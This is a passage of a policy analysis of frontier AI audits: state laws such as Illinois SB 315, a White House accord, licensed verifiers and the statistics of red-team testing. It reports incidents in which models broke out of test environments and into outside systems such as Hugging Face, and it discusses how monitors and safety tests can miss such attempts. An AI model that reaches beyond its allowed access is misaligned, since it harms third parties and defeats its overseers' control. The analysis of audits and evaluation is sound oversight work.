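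The count includes later training as well as the original run. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the original model and another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model exceeds the threshold. But the amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. A rival with a more efficient method might build an equally capable model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations. If that rival had no larger model, the state would not require it to have a framework or an audit.

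The framework only has to cover "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A model that gives thousands of people bad medical advice falls outside the definition, however much harm it does in total.

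### How published standards enter the framework

SB 315 requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. The first is incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The others include the developer's thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company.

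Published standards therefore become audit criteria indirectly. The Act names no standard and doesn't require developers to adopt any, but it does require them to comply with their own frameworks. A developer that writes a voluntary standard into its framework is then legally required to follow it.

How much a framework obliges its developer to do depends on the wording. One developer might write, "We maintain a management system certified to ISO/IEC 42001 that covers all model training." An auditor can ask for the certificate, check its scope and report a deviation if it has lapsed. Another developer might write, "We draw on international standards where relevant." An auditor could confirm little more than that the company had consulted a standard. Under the Act, a cautious company lawyer has good reason to prefer the second wording.

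Even the first sentence would not introduce a safety threshold, since ISO/IEC 42001 contains none. The Act doesn't define industry-consensus best practices, and the companies under audit largely make up the industry whose consensus counts.

### What the annual audit examines

A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. It must also have a framework from that date, so the first auditors may be checking promises made only weeks earlier. The Act doesn't specify what period an audit should cover or when the auditor must finish.

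The auditor checks compliance with all of Section 10 of the Act. Besides publishing and following a framework, a developer must review it at least once a year, publish a report on each new frontier model, and send the state summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has grounds to compare the developer's public claims with its internal test results.

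The auditor's report must describe:

- whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance
- the developer's internal controls, in detail, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them real authority
- the audit's methods, the information the auditor reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

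Suppose a framework promises that outsiders will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and the developer skips the test on one of five models to meet a release date. The auditor would have to decide whether skipping the test was material and, if so, report it with the developer's explanation. The developer might still have "substantially complied". Lawmakers defined neither "substantially" nor "material", so two auditors could disagree about this case or about a late assessment.

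The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and it sets basic rules on their expertise and financial independence. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally means the rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules cover matters such as inventories and bank balances, and would need a lot of adapting before an auditor could use them to examine a test for biological risk. A general standard such as ISAE 3000 would fit better, but the Act doesn't mention it. An auditor will probably have to choose a method and defend it in the report, and none of these rules would settle how safe a model should be.

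Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. In return, the developer may make them read documents on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Under ISAE 3000, an audit file should let another experienced auditor understand the important judgements, and an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to produce one.

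Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact what it needs to to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. State officials can ask for access to the report, though again with redactions. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that the drafters expected officials to obtain one some other way.

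Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue. Violations include skipping the audit, making a prohibited false statement and failing to follow the framework. An unfavourable audit is not itself a violation, but it would help the attorney general build a case.

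### Following the framework and having a good one

Suppose two developers' new models each give dangerous biological help on 8% of a set of 200 test tasks. In its framework, the first developer states that it will not release a model that does so on more than 5%. The second states in its framework that it "evaluates biological risk using suitable methods and applies safeguards where warranted". Both release their models with the same safeguards. An auditor would report a material deviation by the first developer and could easily find that the second had substantially complied, although the risk to the public is the same.

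The first developer could also avoid the problem by changing its benchmark. If it raised the limit from 5% to 10% the day before release, it would have followed its framework. The Act requires it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change. An auditor would need to check which version was in force on the release date, and a reader of the audit should look for recent revisions before relying on a clean result.

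The Act gives an auditor some grounds to object that a framework is too weak. It defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and an auditor could argue that a page of generalities doesn't amount to protocols. The framework must also describe how the developer defines its thresholds, so a developer that mentions no thresholds has arguably left out a required subject. The Act also sets no fixed criteria for the "detailed assessment" of internal controls, which gives a bold auditor some room for criticism.

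These footholds help an auditor object to missing content more than to lax content. A developer that sets its threshold at 50% and explains how it arrived at that figure has covered the subject. The Act requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy" of its safeguards, which leaves that judgement with the developer. It also ties the auditor's recommendations to compliance with Section 10, not to whether compliance makes the models safe enough. An auditor could still comment on a 50% threshold, but the client could reasonably argue that the comment was outside the engagement. Auditors of the EU's platforms had a clearer right to reject their clients' benchmarks but seldom used it.

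### The White House accord and its December deadlines

Illinois's audits are more than a year away. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies are to hire external auditors by the end of this year, and the companies have even less of a benchmark to give those auditors.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the accord as asking the auditor to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that auditors will check whether systems work as their designers intended. The benchmark is therefore whatever the company meant its controls to do. A monitor designed to catch half of a model's attempts to break into outside computers would meet that benchmark by catching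 half, even though the other half would get through.

Another part of the accord comes closer to specifying an outcome. It commits companies to controls that monitor risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that "ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An auditor who took "ensure" literally would count any hack or unintended access as a failure. That would be a demanding test, since Mascellino notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. But under the accord auditors assess the controls, and a company could reply that a control can work as designed and still miss something.

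The companies agreed on dates when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and, according to Stan, announce a roadmap for its technical controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies will have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027. By then they will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

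An auditor may therefore have a roadmap but no finished standards for up to a month. This may not do much harm, because the auditor can spend January learning how the company works and agreeing on the audit's scope. If the company already publishes a framework under California's law, the auditor could also use it as a provisional benchmark. The bigger danger is that a company without standards asks its new auditor to help write them. Desai warns that an assessor's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped design the controls under review.

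"Minimum internal standards" could mean one shared minimum for all six companies or a separate document for each. The word "internal" suggests separate documents. If so, the accord will resemble the state laws without their main safeguard, public disclosure, because the published commitments don't require companies to disclose their standards. The signatories' promised meetings on standards might eventually produce a common text.

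The pledges are voluntary. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the accord names no auditors, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump said that the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which usually pursues companies for deceiving the public and might otherwise have acted against a company that falsely claimed to have honoured the accord. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement "a start", and the text allows that Congress or regulators may one day turn it into law.

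| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor is to assess | Substantial compliance with Section 10, including the developer's own framework | Whether controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended |
| Benchmark | The published framework and the duties in Section 10 | The company's intentions for its controls, with minimum internal standards due by 31 January 2027 |
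| When the company must hire an auditor | Every year from 1 January 2028 | By 31 December 2026 |
| When the auditor must finish | No date | No date |
| Who receives the findings | The public and state officials, with redactions | A committee of the company's board |
| Penalty for having no audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |

An audit under the accord will not exempt a company from an Illinois audit. SB 315 lets developers comply by following federal rules or guidance instead, but only if these include equivalent audits and equivalent reporting of serious safety incidents. The accord does not require companies to report incidents.

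### Whether the laws reward vague promises

The two developers with the 8% models illustrate the main objection to this approach, which is that a company can pass more easily by promising less. Supporters of the state laws have three replies, some stronger than others.

One argument for letting developers write the benchmark is that the risks change too fast for a legislature to write it into law. Ziosi describes a dilemma in which acting too early may entrench ineffective rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. In the year after California passed SB 53, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission, which had been hypothetical risks. A detailed statutory test written in 2025 to catch chatbots that give advice on weapons could have missed all of this, whereas a developer can rewrite its framework in a week. Two contributors to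 Ziosi's report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, companies that benefit from flexible rules, but the reasoning is sound, though limited.

The need for speed is a reason to let developers choose and revise their thresholds, but it doesn't explain why a developer should be able to promise "suitable methods". A threshold can be both precise and easy to revise. A law could require every developer to state a number, a test and a consequence for exceeding the number, and still let the developer choose all three.

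Supporters can also point out that once every large developer has published a framework, customers, journalists and legislators can compare them and ask why one company has a 5% limit and another has none. Illinois has made this easier than New York City did with its hiring audits, where outsiders couldn't tell which employers owed a report. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must file a yearly disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed. In 2028, outsiders will easily be able to see which developers on the list have no framework.

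A weak framework will be harder to act on than a missing one. Readers can't tell whether a 5% limit is stricter than "suitable methods", and a developer may redact its thresholds for public safety reasons. In Europe, two rounds of published platform audits exposed many loose benchmarks, yet companies adopted a common benchmark for protecting minors only after the Commission wrote it. Comparing frameworks may do more good by informing legislators. The Illinois agency must report on frontier model safety and recommend any changes to the Act by 1 January 2029 and every year after that. Its first report can draw on at most a year of frameworks and audits, but later ones will have more.

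The last reply is that a developer can face the same penalties for a materially false or misleading statement about its catastrophic risks, or about following its framework, as for skipping its audit. This should deter companies from announcing that their safeguards are robust when their own tests show otherwise. The Act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

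Legal exposure, though, discourages precise wording in the framework itself, because each precise figure gives a company another way to be caught breaking its commitments. An attorney general can prove that a company broke a 5% limit, but would have great difficulty proving that its methods weren't "suitable". Private lawsuits might weaken this incentive a little. SB 315 gives only the attorney general a right to sue under it, but it leaves claims under other laws intact. In California, Duball reports, a class action over the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, cites SB 53 to argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying the models acted on their own. However, that case depends on what the models did, and a vaguer framework wouldn't make it harder for a company to defend.

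The three replies therefore don't answer the objection, but it applies more to how loosely the laws describe a framework than to letting developers write one. Ziosi lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make in implementing SB 53, so the state could tighten the description without new legislation. Developers are unlikely to write a separate framework for each state, so if California asks for measurable thresholds, auditors in Illinois will have more definite criteria to check against in 2028.

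## Who should choose the benchmark: licensed auditors, standards boards or government

Developers that write their own benchmarks have good reason to keep them vague, so legislators and researchers have proposed giving the job to government-licensed private auditors, a standing board of experts, or government officials. Whoever does it will have to revise the benchmark as models change, answer for it if it turns out to be wrong, and resist companies that want an easier one.

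### Licensed private verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments license private regulators for AI. They argue that legislatures and agencies lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. Under their plan, the government decides what outcome it wants and requires developers to buy regulatory services from a private regulator. The private regulators compete for this business, each with its own rules and tests. The government checks whether they achieve the outcome and can withdraw the licence of any that don't.

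For example, a government might set a maximum rate at which chatbots may give usable help with a biological weapon. One private regulator might attack each model with a thousand prepared requests, while another might have biologists probe it freely for a month. Either could add a new kind of attack to its tests within days, without waiting for a legislature or standards committee to vote. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which sponsored California's law on independent verifiers, says in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* that this approach keeps pace with technology "instead of freezing a single test into law".

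A verifier that can change its tests in a week may tighten or loosen them, depending largely on what its clients want. Suppose two licensed verifiers charge the same fee. The strict one takes two months longer, which costs a developer $10 million in delayed sales, but its review cuts the chance of a serious accident over the next year from 3% to 1%. If an accident would cost the developer $300 million in damages and lost customers, the strict review saves it $6 million on average, which is less than the delay costs, so the developer will choose the lenient verifier. If an accident would cost $1 billion, the average saving is $20 million and the developer will choose the strict one.

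Competition therefore tends to make benchmarks stricter when developers pay for their accidents, and looser when other people bear the losses. Other people bear most of the losses from the worst accidents, because a company can't pay more in damages than everything it owns.

Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to withdraw the licences of lax regulators, but the government would have trouble identifying them from results alone. If each verifier in the example has five clients and accidents are independent, the strict verifier has a 78% chance of a clean record after five years and the lenient one has a 47% chance. A government that counted accidents would often see no difference between them, and waiting for a longer record would be too dangerous when the risks are catastrophic.

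The government would have to look for earlier signs. One is an unusually high pass rate, though a verifier may simply have careful clients. Another is a client that changes verifier after a bad result, as X did when it replaced FTI. The most direct check is to repeat some of the work, for instance by running secret tests on models that a verifier has already passed. New York State's Comptroller rechecked employers' hiring audits and found many potential violations that the city had missed. But to repeat a verifier's tests, the government would need much of the expertise that it relies on verifiers to provide.

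### What California and Virginia enacted

California has passed two laws that borrow from this plan, SB 813 on verifiers and AB 1405 on auditors in general. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both in September 2026, according to CIO Dive.

SB 813 changed a great deal between drafts, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. Under an early draft, the attorney general would have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models as safe. A developer sued over an injury could have used the certificate as a defence. A later draft weakened this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. In the example of the two verifiers, either protection would have made the lenient verifier more attractive by reducing what an accident costs the developer. Legislators dropped the protection, which removed the bill's biggest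 incentive to shop for an easy certificate.

An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a version of the bill in which a new state commission would have set the benchmark by publishing two sets of standards. The minimum set would have covered compliance with California law, and the advanced set would have covered systems that go substantially further. The final text does not include the commission.

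What remains is a way to recognise good auditors. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show their expertise and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. Before settling the criteria, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it must report the groups' findings to the legislature. A verifier may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result.

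The verifiers thus propose the benchmarks, and the agency controls them mainly by deciding which verifiers to designate. Each verifier must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its standards and methods, but the first is due no sooner than 12 months after designation. A verifier that loosened a threshold in its second month might not have to report the change until the following year. The agency's procedures for removing a verifier must cover misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and doubtful competence. A low benchmark that the verifier discloses honestly isn't clearly on that list, although the agency could treat it as evidence of incompetence.

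California also left out two parts of Hadfield and Clark's plan. It sets no outcome for the verifiers to achieve, and it doesn't require developers to hire one, so a developer that considers every verifier too strict can choose not to use any. If somebody sues a developer over harm from its system, an auditor's having followed one of the law's standards is relevant but not conclusive, which gives the developer much less protection than the early drafts offered.

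From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will allow only auditors on a state register to offer "covered" audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines these as checks on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit.

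Running the register may be expensive. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) cites the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier draft. If fees from 50 registered auditors had to cover the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that more easily than a small laboratory that specialises in testing models, so fewer of the people best able to write a technical benchmark might register. The legislature could avoid this by paying part of the cost from the state budget.

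Virginia has been more cautious. As introduced, HB 797 would have let verifiers apply to a state agency for a licence, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The act that passed, printed in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), orders a study instead. A legislative commission must consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist, what standards and methods are already available, what other states do and what a scheme would cost. It has to examine licensing only if it first recommends a framework for verifiers. It seems sensible to ask whether the risks can be measured before licensing people to measure them. The report was due by 1 November 2026. The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended, but the act allows the commission to advise against one.

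### A standing board

Licensing relies on good benchmarks emerging from many firms working separately. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is unlikely. It calls the present rush to write standards "actively harmful" because it produces many inconsistent documents that soon go out of date. The paper proposes a permanent board to develop auditing methods and standards and keep revising them.

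They give four reasons why fixed standards fail:

- Developers keep changing their systems. In less than a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model, the ability to interpret images and the ability to create them.
- Larger models can develop abilities that nobody predicted, so an auditor may not know what to test for.
- People find new ways to use existing models. In early 2023 a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a text model so that they could carry out plans with many steps, which the developer's own evaluations had not anticipated.
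- Other technology changes around the model. A model that writes code may pose no risk of bioterrorism until better software for designing biological agents appears.

These are good reasons to revise standards often, but an outdated standard isn't necessarily harmful. An old test of whether a chatbot gives advice on weapons is still worth passing, even if it can't detect a newer risk such as hacking. The harm comes when readers assume that the old test covers the new risk, and a clear statement of scope in the audit report would make that mistake less likely.

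Manheim and colleagues also want the board to have auditors examine the company's safety culture and its whole development process, from data collection to monitoring after release. They note that US officials ask aviation employees how they perceive their employer's safety culture and how important safety is to their own work. A board could turn such questions into a checkable criterion, such as the share of safety staff who say they could delay a release without harming their careers.

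The harder question is whether the board would set thresholds. The bodies that Manheim and colleagues cite as examples to follow do different jobs. The FASB and the IASB write accounting standards, while a body such as the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, writes rules for auditors. An AI board that only wrote rules for auditors could prescribe how many attacks to run on a model and how to record the results, but not how many successful attacks are too many.

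A board should be faster than a conventional standards committee if it has full-time staff and doesn't need the votes of dozens of national bodies. The EU's Code of Practice, which needed no such votes, took far less time than the EU's harmonised standards. But frequent revision creates problems. If the board tightened a threshold on 1 July, an auditor covering the calendar year would have to apply one version to the spring's models and another to the autumn's, and readers could no longer compare this year's pass rate with last year's. Developers would also need notice of changes, which would delay the most important revisions. The board could handle this with a yearly update and a separate procedure for emergencies.

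A single national board would stop developers from choosing the easiest benchmark within that country. Developers could still put pressure on the board, particularly if its members come from the industry or hope to work there. Manheim and colleagues cite the capture of drug regulation as a warning, and they want the people whom AI harms to help define the standards, along with developers, auditors and governments. They also cite the drug industry as an example of how differing national standards duplicate work and harm consumers, most of all in poorer countries. Who answers for a bad benchmark depends on who can appoint and remove the board's members. A board of experts has a much stronger claim to decide how auditors should work than to decide how much risk the public should accept.

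### Government as author or examiner

Supporters of public standards want elected governments and their agencies to choose the benchmark. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, objected to using California's developer-written frameworks as a national model. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal agencies should be able to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. The agencies could begin with the industry's own commitments and turn the best of them into minimum safety measures. Some in the industry now agree that voluntary standards fall short. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in December 2026 that governments would need to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law", as reported in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

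Government officials don't lose clients by being strict, and voters can remove the politicians who oversee them. But a new government can drop a good benchmark. In 2023, an executive order directed NIST to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, a task that Manheim and colleagues describe as unfunded. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Writing a benchmark into a statute would protect it better, but then only the legislature could update it.

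The legislature would ease this problem by setting the required outcome and the penalty and leaving the tests to a technical agency. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test models, so they have staff who could revise a test about as quickly as a private verifier. However, they would need a new mandate to turn their measurements into pass-or-fail thresholds for developers.

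Three major proposals from members of Congress would give the federal government some of this power. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the policy publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table lists them alongside California's ASSURE Act.

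| Proposal | Who sets the benchmark | Who examines the developer | What can follow a failure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standard | Independent auditors, alongside the new regulator's evaluations | The government can block a dangerous model | House bill, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | In effect, whoever grants approval | The new regulator | An advanced model without approval stays unreleased | Senate proposal |
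| SAFE AI Act | In effect, the new regulator, which could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the company | The government can block a model, and the developer is liable for its unintended actions against others | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| ASSURE Act (California) | Partly the developer, through its own risk assessment | Evaluators whom the state assigns | The state can order a halt to training, use or release | Introduced on 7 December |

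Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, announced at a meeting with lawmakers on 15 September 2026 that the company endorses parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) calls this the company's first support for federally required third-party assessment. The announcement concerned the audits, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI supports a regulator that could block its models. OpenAI may want a federal audit because Illinois would accept an equivalent one in place of the state's own.

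The FRONTIER Act's weak point is that it lacks binding standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's argument about California's law predates this bill but also applies to it, because an agency that can't set minimum measures has to work with whatever the developer promised. The power to block a model partly makes up for this, but it is a drastic remedy, and without a published threshold the government would have to justify each use from scratch, probably in court.

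The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, makes the developer wait for approval, which puts the burden of an unclear benchmark on the company instead of the public. Developers would then want precise criteria, which would reverse the incentive that keeps safety frameworks vague. But approval before release comes too late to prevent harm during development. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face during research, before any release decision. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators inside the company at that stage, although most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

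Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### California's ASSURE Act

The ASSURE Act (AB 1) would strengthen California's SB 53 in response to the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether any of these incidents met SB 53's threshold for reporting to the government, so the public knows about them mainly because companies chose to disclose them. The bill would require a report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk.

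All frontier developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk both before using them internally and before releasing them. The state would also assign evaluators to work inside those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Developers couldn't choose or replace these evaluators, which removes an incentive that could lead verifiers to compete by being lenient. The evaluators might still grow sympathetic to the people they work with every day, so the state should rotate them.

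The California Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, and Newsweek reports that these could suspend a model's training, use or release. Bauer-Kahan's summary doesn't specify the level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. If the final text doesn't either, California will have stronger examiners and remedies than Illinois, but its evaluators may face the same question about what counts as too dangerous.

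A companion bill by State Senator Josh Becker, SB 27, includes a benchmark that is easier to measure. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing resources among risk mitigation, research and serving customers, and outsiders would verify the figures. The emergency office could require a minimum share for risk mitigation. If it chose 10%, an auditor could compare that figure with a company's data-centre logs. The dispute would then be over what counts as risk mitigation, because training a chatbot to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more profitable. A company could also meet the minimum by doing useless safety research.

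California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sponsors both bills with the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project. Legislators will take them up in the session that starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026).

Congress could still overrule the states. Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would stop states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. It relies on private verifiers that the government designates. If it became law as written, developers across the country could be hiring their verifiers while California's plan to assign evaluators remained on hold.

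## What model tests and access allow an auditor to conclude

Whoever writes the benchmark, some of its criteria will concern a model's behaviour, which an auditor can't check from dates and signatures. Suppose a criterion requires that a chatbot give usable help with a biological weapon in fewer than 1% of the cases where somebody asks for it. The auditor sends it 300 such requests and gets 300 refusals. Four steps lead from the risk to a conclusion, and each can introduce an error:

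1. **From the risk to the tasks.** The auditor chooses requests to represent the risk. If they all ask for recipes, the test misses the user who already has a recipe and wants to know why an experiment failed.
2. **From the tasks to a score.** A person or another AI model decides which answers count as usable help. If this grader overlooks one dangerous answer in five, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of 1.25%.
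3. **From the score to the threshold.** Scores often have no clear meaning by themselves. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, asks whether 90% is excellent or merely good. A limit of 1% may be far too lax if nobody has worked out how much harm it allows.
4. **From the threshold to the conclusion.** The auditor generalises from 300 requests, put to one version of the chatbot, to everything the public will ask of the product. Chance, a later update or a different kind of user can make the generalisation wrong.

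*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that the wording of prompts and the model's settings are part of what a test measures, so the criterion has to specify those too. A published report must condense all this, but *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* argues that readers should still be able to follow each step, including how the developer's safeguards affected the final judgement of risk.

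### What a clean result supports

Suppose the chatbot's true failure rate is p. If the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, because a chatbot that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. The result supports "below 1%" but no stronger claim, such as "below 0.1%", because a chatbot that failed 0.2% of the time would still have a 55% chance of passing all 300.

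| Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) applies the same formula outside chatbots, to object detection by laser scanners. It notes that the number of trials the formula gives is necessary but not sufficient, since any failure raises it. To support "below 1%", an auditor needs 299 trials if none fail and 473 if one does.

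The stricter criterion suggested earlier requires safeguards to block at least 99% of a fixed set of 1,000 prohibited requests. Safeguards that miss ten of them just meet it. But if the 1,000 are a sample of all the prohibited requests people might make, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.7%. The criterion should therefore specify whether the limit applies to the measured failure rate or to the upper bound on the true rate.

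*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared eight public test sets using this arithmetic. The largest had 2,100 items. Sets of this size are large enough to test for harms that occur about once in 100 requests, so a clean result is real evidence of safety at that rate. They are much too small for harms that occur once in 10,000 requests. A model with that failure rate would still produce a clean result on a set of 520 prompts 95% of the time.

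Kaur also shows how the stakes affect the size of the test. If a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, it should require 915 trials before accepting a clean result as showing a failure rate of 0.5% and not 1%. To distinguish 0.005% from 0.01%, it should require about 92,000. If a biologist took ten minutes to grade each answer, 915 answers would take about four working weeks and 92,000 would take more than seven years. An AI grader would be much faster, but the auditor would then have to test the grader.

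Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models may process billions of queries a day, while test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands. To estimate risk at larger scales, they measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, even when it hadn't yet produced one, and extrapolated from the riskiest queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts would help an auditor decide where to test further. They are less suitable for a pass or fail decision, because a forecast of 0.5% could mean a true risk of 5%, and the method assumes that real queries resemble the test queries.

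### Repeated prompts, attackers and new uses

The 3/n bound requires independent trials, but test writers often produce prompts by rewording a few templates. Suppose the 300 requests are 30 templates with ten wordings each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. The auditor then has the equivalent of about 158 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%.

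Testing each prompt only once can also miss dangerous answers, because a model's answers vary from run to run. A prompt that produces a dangerous answer once in 200 attempts will look harmless on a single try 99.5% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) warns that single-try tests can give a false sense of security. It proposes sampling from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers far more often, then correcting for the alteration. If the altered version gives a certain harmful answer 10,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of an occurrence. Making such a version normally requires access to the model's internals.

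An attacker violates the assumption more severely, because somebody who wants dangerous help sends many requests. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 500 attempts would succeed at least once 92% of the time, even though the chatbot meets the 1% limit. A skilled attacker would succeed even more often by learning from each refusal. Kaur therefore counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. By the same arithmetic, five campaigns that all fail support only the claim that fewer than 45% of such campaigns would succeed.

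Expert attacks can still be good evidence. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. Kaur calculates that an ordinary test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 requests. But the auditor has to know the 90% figure, which means trying the attack on a model that is known to be dangerous. Kaur writes that developers often build such models but almost never report how well the attack worked on them.

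A clean result can be irrelevant if the public uses the model differently from how it was tested. If all 300 requests were in English, and 5% of the public's requests come in a language in which the safeguards fail half the time, the overall failure rate is at least 2.5%, and no number of English trials would reveal it. Kaur compared two well-known sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary users, so they don't show how closely the prompts resemble real attacks, of which nobody has published a large collection.

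### Whether a test measures the risk

A test score can be precise without measuring what an auditor needs to know. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what somebody claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. In its example, a model does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and people too readily infer that it has general reasoning ability. Safety auditors usually make the opposite inference, from a low score to the lack of an ability. For example, an auditor might infer from a low score on a virology quiz that a model can't help with a weapon, though the quiz never tested whether it can guide somebody through laboratory work.

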